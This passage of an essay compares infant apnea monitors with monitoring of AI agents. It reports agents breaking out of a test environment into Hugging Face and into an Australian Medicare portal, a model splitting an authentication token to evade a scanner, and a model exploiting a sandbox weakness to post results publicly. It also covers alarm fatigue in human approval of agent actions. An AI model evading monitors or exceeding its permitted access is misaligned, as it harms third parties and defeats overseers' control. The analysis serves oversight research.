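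Aequitron later decided to report every death and serious injury it learned of, whether or not a report was justified. GAO worried that this would lead to too many reports. Like a parent with an oversensitive alarm, the FDA was already receiving so many that they had become harder to handle.

### Coverage, delay and authority in AI monitoring

Researchers have begun to divide the case for an AI monitor into similar steps. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators embedded at a developer should test separate claims, including that monitors cover all internal uses of a model, that they would detect an agent operating out of control, and that they are trustworthy. The proposal covers detection and disclosure but deliberately leaves out blocking, so a developer could satisfy all the claims and still be unable to stop an agent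 from causing damage.

Monitoring coverage corresponds to whether the baby is connected to the monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, which is impressive but covers only one kind of use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed-off environment during a test of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards for the test so that the results would show the models' true capabilities.

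The report also claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident. According to a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the agents reached Hugging Face. Henry argues that monitoring was not running, and so had not failed. The deaths that Meny and colleagues investigated were similar, in that a monitor was available but most families had not used it properly.

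As with those deaths, this does not show that the monitor would have prevented the harm. OpenAI was judging its own monitor after the incident, when it already knew the details. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had already missed earlier signs. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Agents also caused an outage in OpenAI's research infrastructure in early July. A day's warning would have helped only if the security team had understood it better than staff understood these signs.

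*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research that found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July. By late October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, extending coverage to the kind of test in which the Hugging Face incident began.

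Delay is a more serious problem for some AI monitors than for infant monitors. OpenAI designed its March 2026 system to review a session within 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a three-hour session, the review could come nearly three and a half hours later. OpenAI says its newer system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, which is realistic when an incident develops over days but less realistic when an agent deletes a database in a few seconds.

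The next step depends on who has the authority to stop the system. A parent can pick up a baby without asking permission, but an engineer who reads a flag may not know who owns the agent, may lack the access to stop it, or may hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run on weak evidence. OpenAI requires its teams to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly disprove a high-priority alert. This rule helps because it settles in advance what to do when nobody is sure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also planned to centralise its incident response.

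A late response can reverse some kinds of harm but not others. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, cancel a stolen password or undo a bad change to a program. If an agent leaks confidential data, however, the company cannot make people forget what they have seen, and it may never find every copy. Stopping the agent at that point limits further damage but does not undo the leak.

### The Medicare portal breach

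In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it accessed both public and non-public files. Emails and messages that the government later released to parliament show how long the response took. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

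| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI had documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
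| 19 September | The news had reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach, and most of the rest came between then and when it told Australia. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. After someone had detected the problem, the warning still had to reach people who could act on it.

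Reviewing the session promptly might not have prevented the breach. The agent needed at most about an hour, so a monitor that read the session afterwards could easily have flagged it only after the agent had the files. But OpenAI could then have warned Australia the same day. Instead, the vulnerability apparently stayed open for almost three months, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Unlike an infant monitor's alarm, which cannot help the baby if it comes too late, a late flag can still prevent a second break-in.

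The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access. Australia's Prime Minister still criticised the company's response. If the files had contained medical records, a faster warning would have mattered far more, though it could not have made the records private again.

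### Looking for what an AI monitor missed

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. Nobody could have reviewed the Model 8200's misses this way, because an ordinary home monitor kept no record of the breathing it had misread. An AI developer can store a full record of every session, whether or not a monitor flagged it, and check it again with a better monitor. This can uncover missed events only if the record is complete and someone searches it.

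One way to look for misses is to compare the monitor's flags with what people notice. By March 2026, OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything that employees had reported on their own. This is a fairly easy test, because behaviour obvious enough for an employee to report may also be easy for a monitor to detect. OpenAI now also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. As in the mannequin test, the researchers know when an event has occurred, but a simulated event may be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

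Another method is to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic, but an audit of rare events has to be very large. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged sessions and find no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 3,000 missed incidents in a million sessions. To rule out more than 100 missed incidents per million, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find nothing, and they would have to be able to recognise every incident they read.

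### Blocking an action before it happens

Unlike a home monitor, some AI monitors can stop the harmful event themselves. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitors that can trigger human review or an automated safeguard when they detect worrying behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists safeguards that block actions as a separate item from monitoring. The action check in Claude Code is one such safeguard.

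Blocking takes fewer steps than an alarm because nobody has to wake up, read a flag or find out who may stop the agent. The safeguard has to be in use, recognise the dangerous action and stop it. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, all three succeed 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the five steps of an infant alarm. Blocking is most valuable for harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of private data.

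The drawback of a blocking safeguard is that it has to allow or stop an action based only on what the agent has done so far, while a reviewer who reads the finished session can see how everything turned out. Waiting for a slow and careful judgement before every action would also make the agent much less useful. A developer can therefore use a quick check before risky actions and a more thorough review afterwards to find what the check let through.

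Even a safeguard that blocks actions works only when it is switched on. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Developers sometimes have a good reason to remove safeguards, since they need to know what a model can do without them. But an agent in such a test may be both more capable and less restricted than anything the public can use, so the test environment needs its own way to stop actions that reach the outside world.

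## Anxiety, alarm fatigue and false reassurance

A home monitor affects the parents who rely on it, even if the baby never has a dangerous pause in breathing. Its alarms can cause anxiety and, after many false alarms, alarm fatigue, in which parents respond more slowly or not at all. On quiet nights, parents may feel false reassurance, trusting a silent monitor more than they should. People who supervise AI agents probably feel less anxiety than parents do, but there is better evidence that they tire of checking.

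### How parents felt

Doctors were studying the strain on families by 1978, when Steinschneider, whose 1972 paper had prompted home monitoring, co-wrote a paper on the monitor's impact on family life. In 1986 he co-wrote a controlled prospective study of mothers' emotions and health. Such studies need a comparison group because most parents of a newborn are tired and worried even without a monitor.

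In 1999 Abendroth and colleagues published a questionnaire study of 104 parents, some with monitored babies and some without. According to the summary in *Should home apnea monitoring be recommended to prevent SIDS?*, stress rose in all the families. Two weeks after the birth, depression and hostility were more common among the parents with monitors. There was one extra case of depression for every 7 parents with a monitor (about 14 percentage points) and one extra case of hostility for every 12 (about 8 points).

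These are large effects if the monitors caused them. But doctors normally give monitors to the babies they worry about most, and having a sicker baby could make parents depressed even without a monitor.

The same study's results were much more positive a year later. Of the parents who had used the monitor consistently, 83 percent said it had made them feel more secure, and 69 percent thought it had helped. Both findings can be true, since a parent may be miserable in the first weeks and grateful later. The later figures also exclude parents who stopped using the monitor. If 50 families took one home and only 30 kept using it, 83 percent would be 25 families, or half of those who started. Nearly all of these parents also had a healthy child by then, like the families who wrote to thank Healthdyne.

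A larger study, *Home apnea monitoring and disruptions in family life* (Ahmann, Wulff and Meny, 1992), found less distress. It used telephone interviews and postal questionnaires to compare 93 families who had a monitored baby with matched families whose babies did not need a monitor. Across 12 aspects of family life, the only significant difference was that mothers of monitored babies were more likely to be in poor health.

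Even that difference may be due to chance. If monitors had no effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. But the study was also small enough to miss real effects. If 20 percent of the comparison mothers and 34 percent of the monitored mothers were depressed, a gap like the one in the 1999 study, researchers with 93 families in each group would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

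So monitors may well make some parents more depressed in the first weeks, but there is no good evidence of lasting damage to family life. There is no good evidence of an emotional benefit either. In *Monitors*, the British SIDS charity the Lullaby Trust tells parents there is no evidence that monitors improve their mental health. The charity still tends to recommend simple movement monitors, including in its own Care of Next Infant programme.

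The case for reassurance is strongest for parents who have already lost a baby. In Braceworks' article on the monitor debate, Richard Goldstein, a paediatrician in Boston, describes bereaved parents who stay awake night after night to watch their next child. They know a monitor won't prevent SIDS, but it may let them move a few feet from the cot and sleep, which is a benefit even if the monitor never saves a life.

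### Alarm fatigue at home

Evidence on how parents responded to repeated false alarms is limited. Matthew Gannons, a doctor who commented on the 2004 review, wrote that in his experience parents always stopped using the monitor early "because of the constant false alarms." This is only one doctor's account, and Silvestri and colleagues found much steadier use, but only in the first days at home. Gannons may have been describing what happened weeks later.

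Some loss of urgency is reasonable. A parent who has answered 100 alarms and found nothing wrong each time can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 percent of alarms are real. But even a 1 percent chance would justify getting up, because the baby could die. Fatigue becomes dangerous when a parent who expects a false alarm stops checking.

Other parents may instead have believed their false alarms and become more afraid rather than less attentive. In the 1991 study of younger siblings of SIDS victims, parents reported hundreds of slow heart rates that the recordings did not confirm. A parent who believes the baby nearly died will probably answer the next alarm quickly, and be frightened.

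### Whether monitors make parents careless

The American Academy of Pediatrics worries that parents with a monitor will become complacent and follow safe sleep advice less closely, for example by letting a baby sleep on its stomach or under loose blankets. *An Update on Infant Safe Sleep Recommendations* (2022) calls this a major concern with over-the-counter devices. Rachel Moon, who oversaw the Academy's guidelines, fears that monitors will give parents a sense of invincibility.

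Jordan Monroe, a co-founder of the monitor maker Owlet, told the same reporter that he puts his children in a car seat, "but that doesn't mean I drive faster." The comparison is not very close, because few parents are tempted to speed every night. Parents whose baby screams on its back and settles on its stomach have a strong reason to relax the rule about back sleeping, and they could use a monitor as an excuse.

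In *Breathing Monitors & SIDS*, Joe (2026), a parent who bought a monitor against medical advice, makes a better objection. He points out that the claim about complacency is as poorly researched as the claim that monitors save lives, so doctors who reject the second for lack of evidence should not treat the first as established. The Academy presents complacency as a concern rather than a finding, but parents reading official guidance could easily miss the difference.

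Parents' online discussions are only indirect evidence. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome on Facebook* analysed discussions from 20 main posts, half of which involved sleeping devices or monitors. Mothers encouraged one another to use them to cope with their fear of SIDS. When one mother asked about a baby who preferred to sleep on its stomach, many others endorsed the practice. The study shows that enthusiasm for devices and bad advice about sleep appear in the same discussions, but it does not show that owning a monitor made anyone less careful.

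Even a small change in parents' behaviour could outweigh a monitor's benefit. One of the studies behind the 2004 review found that sleeping face down multiplied the odds of SIDS by about seven, although with a wide margin of error. If 10 percent of babies slept this way, and monitors led parents to let 15 percent do so, deaths would rise by about 19 percent. The monitors would then have to prevent about 16 percent of all SIDS deaths to offset this increase.

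Researchers could test the claim without counting deaths. If they gave monitors to a random half of 1,400 families and then checked how the babies were sleeping, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in unsafe sleep from 10 to 15 percent. Comparing families who buy monitors with families who don't would be misleading because, as Moon says, buyers tend to be well off and their babies are already at lower risk.

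### What silence is worth

How much confidence a silent monitor warrants depends mainly on its sensitivity. For the earlier example of one million AI sessions with 100 real incidents and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the table shows the risk that remains in the sessions the monitor does not flag.

| Sensitivity | Sessions flagged | Incidents missed | Incidents among unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
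| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | about 1,020 | 80 | about 1 in 12,500 |
| 50% | about 1,050 | 50 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | about 1,090 | 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |

When flags are rare, a simple approximation gives the same results:

risk in an unflagged session ≈ base rate × (1 − sensitivity)

A session without a flag carries a tenth of the risk of an unmonitored one if the monitor has 90 percent sensitivity, but four fifths of the risk if sensitivity is 20 percent, which is hardly better than having no monitor.

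These monitors would be hard to tell apart from their flags alone. The good one flags about 1,090 sessions and the poor one about 1,020, so both leave about 99.9 percent of sessions unflagged. Low sensitivities are also realistic. The action check in Claude Code stopped 83 percent of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's own sample but only 19 percent of the unauthorised ones in the harder outside test. Whether a user can be confident that nothing is wrong when the check stops nothing depends on which of those tests is closer to their work.

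The Lullaby Trust gives an example in which a monitor's silence is almost no evidence that the baby is well. A movement monitor used in a car or pram can register the vehicle's movement as the baby's, so it may stay quiet even if the baby stops moving. Parents can't tell this silence from that of a monitor on a healthy baby.

Experience won't correct the mistake, because the harm is rare. The American rate in 2019 was 1 SIDS death in 3,000 babies, and 90 percent of SIDS deaths occur in the first six months, so the average risk on any night in that period is about 1 in 600,000. A parent with a broken monitor will almost certainly find a healthy baby every morning and see no reason to distrust the device.

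Manufacturers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Monroe said that Owlet had monitored nearly a million babies and had received no report of one dying while the Smart Sock was actively monitoring it. At average risk, about 330 in a million babies would die of SIDS, but that figure can't be compared directly with Owlet's zero, because babies wear the sock for only part of the time, many families may stop using it early, and bereaved parents may not write to the company. Moon knew of two babies who had died with a consumer monitor on, because the parents had called to ask why. In both cases, she said, the manufacturer claimed to have no record that the device was on. Monroe conceded that the lack of reports did not necessarily mean that no babies had died.

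### Approving by habit

Alarm fatigue is easier to study in people who supervise AI agents, because software records every decision they make. When Claude Code asked users to approve each command, the user was in effect the monitor. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped paying attention, because if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share.

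To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to slip in something they should refuse. The study of 1,053 paid testers did this with a dangerous command. Early in a session, testers refused it about 17 percent of the time, but Anthropic reports that this fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of all requests, so by then the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse any request.

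This is the most direct evidence of alarm fatigue in AI oversight, but it has weaknesses. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. People who click through requests without reading them also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline could reflect who was still being tested late in a session rather than fatigue. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these approvals with its classifier.

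Other research makes the decline plausible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work on browser warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. The question is still new for AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes that people check requests less closely as the requests accumulate, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

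Many users have gone further and switched the requests off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. These users resemble the parents Gannons described, though they may have had less reason to be afraid.

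A slower change of the same kind may affect people who review finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone reviews before they are added. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

| What the researchers measured | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
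|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Share sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues favour habit over better agents as the explanation for the rise in approval, although all four of the main agents received updates during the period and the study had no direct measure of code quality. They have three main reasons. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments, which suggests that they were inspecting the code less.

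None of these reasons is decisive. For any one reviewer, experience and the date increase together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Better agents would raise the approval of agents' code without changing the approval of human code. Reviewers comment mostly when they want something changed, so they will comment less on better code, however closely they read it. The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it.

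The study therefore doesn't show whether the reviewers became careless or correctly learned to trust the agents. Planting known faults in a few pull requests would settle this, as the dangerous commands did for approval requests. A company could test its own reviewers this way to measure their sensitivity, which it needs to know before it counts human review as a safeguard.

People do object when a question is worth their time. In Claude Code, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just prefer another design, but they show that people read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests confirming the goal and scope with the user at the start, letting low-risk actions proceed, and asking only about the risky ones. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers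 and rechecking long runs of approvals.

### Users who receive a wrong flag

A false alarm can also interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of these safeguards conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

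Letting the user decide limits the harm from a false flag, but it brings back the problem of habit. Someone who has dismissed 20 false pauses will be inclined to dismiss the next one. The user also shares the agent's goal of finishing the task, and so has a reason to believe the monitor is wrong. It is not yet known how often users dismiss correct alerts.

Distress among wrongly flagged users is also conjecture. An employee whose agent sets off an alert may fear being blamed, or may avoid legitimate work that tends to cause alerts, such as testing a company's defences. These effects are plausible, but there are no surveys of AI users comparable to the questionnaires that researchers gave to parents.

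### Reading a count of zero

In its March 2026 account of monitoring its staff's coding agents, OpenAI reported that no real session had reached the top severity level. This could mean that nothing very bad had happened, or that the monitor couldn't recognise the worst incidents.

The count does rule out some possibilities. If the monitor catches 90 percent of top-level incidents, it has only a 1 percent chance of missing two out of two, so zero alerts would be strong evidence that at most one had occurred. With 20 percent sensitivity, it would miss all of 13 incidents about one time in twenty. With 1 percent sensitivity, it would miss all of 300 incidents about as often.

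OpenAI cannot measure this sensitivity on real cases because it has not found any at that level. Staged incidents are the only substitute, but the real sensitivity may be lowest for the worst incidents, since an agent deliberately deceiving its developer would have a reason to avoid looking suspicious.

One of OpenAI's own cases shows how an agent can keep a monitor from raising an alarm. A scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program was running, so that the complete token never appeared in the text. The lack of an alarm would then not have shown that the model was respecting the block. A baby cannot evade a home monitor in this way. The model did write in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, so someone reading that reasoning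 would have known.

The same model also showed that a clean result from one kind of check may not hold for the next model. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured the model's unwanted behaviour. In one evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI discovered the problems because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It then paused access.

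By September, OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The March count of zero could still have been correct, since these reports concern a later period and in some cases probably different models or uses. But that count covered only the sessions OpenAI had monitored up to then, and it was a poor guide to what more persistent agents would do a few months later. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats monitoring as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses where each falls short.

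### Whether monitors lead to more access

Developers openly say they give agents more freedom when they have a monitor. OpenAI restored limited access to the long-running model after adding a monitor that reviews entire sessions. It first replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Nuro, a vehicle company and Anthropic customer, uses automatic review to run research agents overnight.

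Allowing a monitored AI to do more is not necessarily complacent, since a working safeguard is a good reason to do so and the extra work has value. Anthropic reports that business users of automatic review complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may already have been more productive. It would be a mistake, however, to grant access on the assumption that the monitor is more sensitive than it is.

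Suppose that agents would cause 100 harmful incidents a year without a monitor, and that a monitor prevents 80 percent of them, leaving 20. If the developer then gives the agents five times as much work of the same risk, the total returns to 100. If the monitor prevents only 20 percent, just 25 percent more work brings the total back to 100. A developer who increased the work fivefold in the belief that the monitor prevented 80 percent, when it really prevented 20 percent, would have 400 incidents a year instead of 100.

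It is still conjecture that any developer has made this mistake. There are no published figures on how much access a company granted because of a monitor, or on how much harm followed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes a related hypothesis that individual developers check an agent's approval requests less closely when they watch its output and interrupt when needed. Such a developer would be the nearest equivalent of a parent who buys a monitor and stops worrying about loose blankets.

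Anthropic still recommends that people review what Claude does when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. Its own testers were poor at reviewing Claude's actions, but someone who examines one important change a week may be far more alert than someone who has already answered 50 requests that day.

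## What would count as proof that a monitor protects

A monitor's protective value is the harm that its use prevents:

protective value = harm without the monitor − harm with the monitor

If 2 in every 1,000 babies would die of SIDS without monitors and 1 in 1,000 would die with them, monitors prevent one death per 1,000 babies, or half the risk. Nobody can observe the same baby both with and without a monitor, so researchers must compare a group with monitors to a group without them. The comparison is fair only if both groups were at equal risk at the start.

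The difference includes every effect of having the monitor, helpful or harmful. The Lullaby Trust's *Movement Monitors* (2025), a guide for health workers who support bereaved families, suggests that a monitor can help parents make sure the baby sleeps on its back, but warns that babies can become entangled in the sensor leads. A count of deaths would reflect both of these effects, which a test of the monitor's accuracy would miss.

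A count of alarms or rescues does not prove that a monitor protects. In one home-monitoring programme, 64 infants at raised risk had 908 alarms for apnea by the age of six months. Someone shook the baby on 70 occasions and used a bag and mask on two, and all 64 infants survived. These 72 interventions are not evidence of 72 saved lives, because even at ten times the average SIDS risk of 2 in 1,000, we would expect only about one of these babies to die without a monitor, and there would be a 27 percent chance that none did.

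### Unproven is weaker than disproved

No study has shown that home monitors reduce SIDS. This is weaker than saying that studies have shown they do not, but writers often replace the first claim with the second. An April 2026 leaflet from the Lullaby Trust says that monitors "have not been shown to prevent" SIDS, and later that research shows they "do not prevent SIDS".

Doctors also write as if monitors had been proved ineffective. King (2014) wrote in *Marketing wearable home baby monitors* that studies had shown monitors to have no effect on SIDS in healthy infants, but one of the three works he cited, the main CHIME paper, did not test this. Sodini and colleagues write that several studies have "clearly demonstrated" that monitors are ineffective, although they say they did no formal meta-analysis because there was no randomised controlled trial.

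To show that monitors don't work, a trial would need enough deaths to rule out any worthwhile reduction in the death rate. Suppose 1,000 babies have monitors, another 1,000 do not, and two die in each group. The death rates are equal, but with so few deaths, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from an 86 percent reduction in deaths to a sevenfold increase.

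The American Academy of Pediatrics was more careful in *Apnea, sudden infant death syndrome, and home monitoring* (2003), which says that multiple studies had been "unable to establish the alleged efficacy" of monitors. That is the right conclusion, though there are also reasons to expect little benefit. Long pauses in breathing do not seem to lead to most SIDS deaths. Richard Goldstein, a Boston paediatrician interviewed for Undark magazine's article on the monitor debate, also thinks that many of these deaths involve a breakdown in how the heart and lungs respond to a lack of oxygen, and that a parent cannot shake a baby out of it. These arguments about how babies die make a large benefit unlikely, but they do not measure how much monitors help.

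### What the infant studies compared

*Apnoea monitors compared with weighing scales for siblings after cot death* (Emery, Waite and colleagues, 1985) reports one small randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned parents who had lost a baby to receive either a monitor or scales for weighing their next baby every day. Both groups kept a symptom diary and had a weekly visit from a health visitor. This was a good design because both groups had a daily task and regular support, so the monitor was the main difference between them.

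Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was far too small to show whether monitoring affected it. The results suggested that a proper evaluation would need at least 6,000 babies, which seemed unachievable. Even a trial of 6,000 could detect a halving of deaths only if about 15 in 1,000 of these babies would otherwise have died, more than seven times the average risk at the time.

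The parents' reactions show why popularity is poor evidence of protection. Both the monitors and the scales gave parents confidence, although scales cannot restart a baby's breathing. When the time came to stop, 60 percent of parents were reluctant to give up the monitor, compared with 26 percent for the scales. Nearly all the parents valued the health visitor and the diary.

In a later review, *Can home monitoring reduce mortality in infants at increased risk...*, Strehle, Gray and colleagues (2012) searched the literature up to June 2010 and found eleven studies. Only one, probably the trial with the scales, compared monitoring with a control intervention. They graded the other ten as much weaker evidence and concluded that there was no high-level evidence of a benefit.

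Much of the weaker evidence consists of case reports. In 1986, the NIH panel sorted those it had seen into apneas that someone had interrupted, deaths in families who may not have used the monitor properly, and deaths despite a proper response. A supporter can credit the monitor for the interrupted apneas and blame the family for the deaths where it may have been misused, while a critic can point to the deaths despite a proper response. Case reports can't settle whether monitors protect babies without records of all the monitored babies and a suitable comparison group.

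#### National death rates

The panel also looked at communities that had tracked SIDS for a decade or more. Their SIDS rates varied from year to year but had not fallen perceptibly since home monitoring began. Deaths from other causes had fallen sharply, so it was unlikely that a rise in another cause of death was hiding a drop in SIDS deaths due to monitors.

This rules out a large effect on the whole population, but not on the few babies who had monitors. Suppose that 1 percent of babies had monitors, that these babies were at five times the average risk, and that monitors halved it. Monitored babies would account for 5 percent of SIDS deaths, and halving their risk would reduce the overall rate by 2.5 percent, from 2 per 1,000 to 1.95. That change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. The panel noted that too few SIDS victims had a history of apnea for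 monitoring that group to have a visible effect.

Spitzer used a trend to argue the other way. The American SIDS rate, he wrote, was already falling before doctors began recommending back sleeping in 1992, and the spread of home monitoring was a possible reason. His argument has the same weakness, because monitors could not have caused much of a national decline if only a small share of babies had them. He acknowledged that better treatment of premature babies might also have contributed.

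#### Why monitored babies can die more often

Malloy and Hoffman used the 1988 national survey to compare monitor use among babies who had died of SIDS and living babies. Among black infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, the odds of dying of SIDS were almost four times as high for those with a monitor as for those without one (odds ratio 3.93).

The monitors probably did not cause these deaths. Malloy and Hoffman suggest that doctors tended to give monitors to the infants at highest risk. This can make even a very good monitor look dangerous. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 4,000 of 20,000 babies are fragile and have a 4 percent risk of dying. The other 16,000 have a 0.25 percent risk. Doctors give monitors to most of the fragile babies and few of the others, and the monitors prevent half of the deaths.

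| Group | Fragile babies | Other babies | Deaths if nobody had a monitor | Actual deaths | Actual deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor | 3,200 | 800 | 130 | 65 | 16.3 |
| Without a monitor | 800 | 15,200 | 70 | 70 | 4.4 |

The monitors save 65 babies, yet babies with monitors die 3.7 times as often as babies without them. An analyst who knew which babies were fragile could find the benefit by comparing equally fragile babies with and without monitors. Malloy and Hoffman did adjust their odds ratio, but an adjustment can only use recorded survey data, and a doctor may prescribe a monitor because of something about the baby that no survey covers.

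The ratio is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 14.17. It was the only significant result among six groups (black and non-black infants in each of three birth-weight ranges). If monitors made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26 percent. Malloy and Hoffman concluded that the protective effect was unclear, and the data do not support a stronger conclusion either way.

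#### Records from monitoring programmes

The most favourable evidence comes from Gary Freed, who ran an apnea centre in Atlanta for 20 years. According to Undark, Freed and three colleagues summarised the records of more than 8,000 patients in a 2002 commentary. Their data suggested that babies in the programme died of SIDS at a lower rate than babies in the general population, even though doctors considered them high-risk. Five died of SIDS, only one of them while connected to a monitor.

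Whether five deaths is a low number depends on the death rate we would expect without monitors. At the American rate of 1990, about 1.3 per 1,000, we would expect ten deaths among 8,000 average babies, and five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Half that rate is more realistic for later years, because the national rate was falling, and at that rate we would expect five deaths. If the babies really were at much higher risk than average, five deaths would be surprisingly few.

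The low number would still not show that the alarms were responsible. The centre's staff also watched the monitor data for medical problems, which may have led to treatment. Families who stayed with the programme may have been more careful than average, and staff may not have heard about every death after a family returned its monitor. A control group with the same care but no monitor would have accounted for most of these possibilities.

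Four of the five babies were off the monitor when they died. This looks like more persuasive evidence, but its strength depends on how much of the time babies were on monitors. If the monitors did nothing and babies spent 15.5 hours a day on them, the median in the study by Silvestri and colleagues, the chance that at most one of five deaths would happen on a monitor would be only 6 percent. If most families had stopped using monitors by the time of the deaths, so that babies were on them only a fifth of the time, the chance would be 74 percent.

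Joe, the parent who bought a monitor against medical advice, calls Freed's data the only indicative evidence either way. He says Freed found a lower rate of SIDS in babies connected to monitors than in babies who were not. That comparison could mislead, because a baby may be off the monitor for reasons that also affect its risk, such as sleeping in a parent's bed.

Spitzer's record of more than 3,000 infants, with no deaths among the premature ones, has a more obvious flaw. His programme monitored only about 45 percent of its premature infants, for an average of four and a half weeks. More than half therefore survived without a monitor, and most of the others must have spent much of the dangerous period without one.

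CHIME cannot show whether monitors protect babies, because it had no comparison group without monitors. According to Undark, two of its infants died of SIDS, neither while on a monitor. That is weak evidence that monitors protect, because the recordings covered only about 15 percent of the six months. Even if monitors were useless, there would be a 72 percent chance that both deaths fell outside the monitored hours.

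### If the noise of the alarm wakes the baby

All of these studies treat the alarm as a way to summon help. Joe proposes that the loud noise may itself help by rousing a baby who has stopped breathing. A parent would then find the baby breathing normally and report a false alarm, even though the monitor had worked.

He bases this on research into infants who had survived a life-threatening event. He says they woke by themselves less often than other babies, but a noise did not have to be any louder to wake them. Some manufacturers use a similar idea in their monitors. The Lullaby Trust guide describes a clip-on monitor, the Snuza HeroMD, that vibrates gently after 15 seconds without movement to rouse the baby, and sounds an alarm if the baby still hasn't moved five seconds later.

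The idea that the alarm's noise ends the apnea is plausible, but it cannot explain most false alarms. Event recorders also store the signals from before the alarm, and in the 1989 study 92 percent of the recorded events came from movement, loose leads or other false readings, so there was no apnea to end. The idea could apply only to the remaining 8 percent, and some of those were slow heart rates rather than pauses in breathing.

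Without waiting for any deaths, researchers could test whether the alarm's noise rouses babies. They could give every family a working monitor and randomly choose whether the alarm sounds beside the cot or only in the parents' bedroom. If the noise rouses babies, pauses in breathing should end sooner after the alarm in the first group, before any parent has reached the cot. A positive result would show that noise can end a pause, though not that the pause would otherwise have killed the baby.

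### How many babies a trial needs

Suppose that p₁ is the risk of death without a monitor and p₂ the risk with one. The number of babies that a trial needs in each group is approximately

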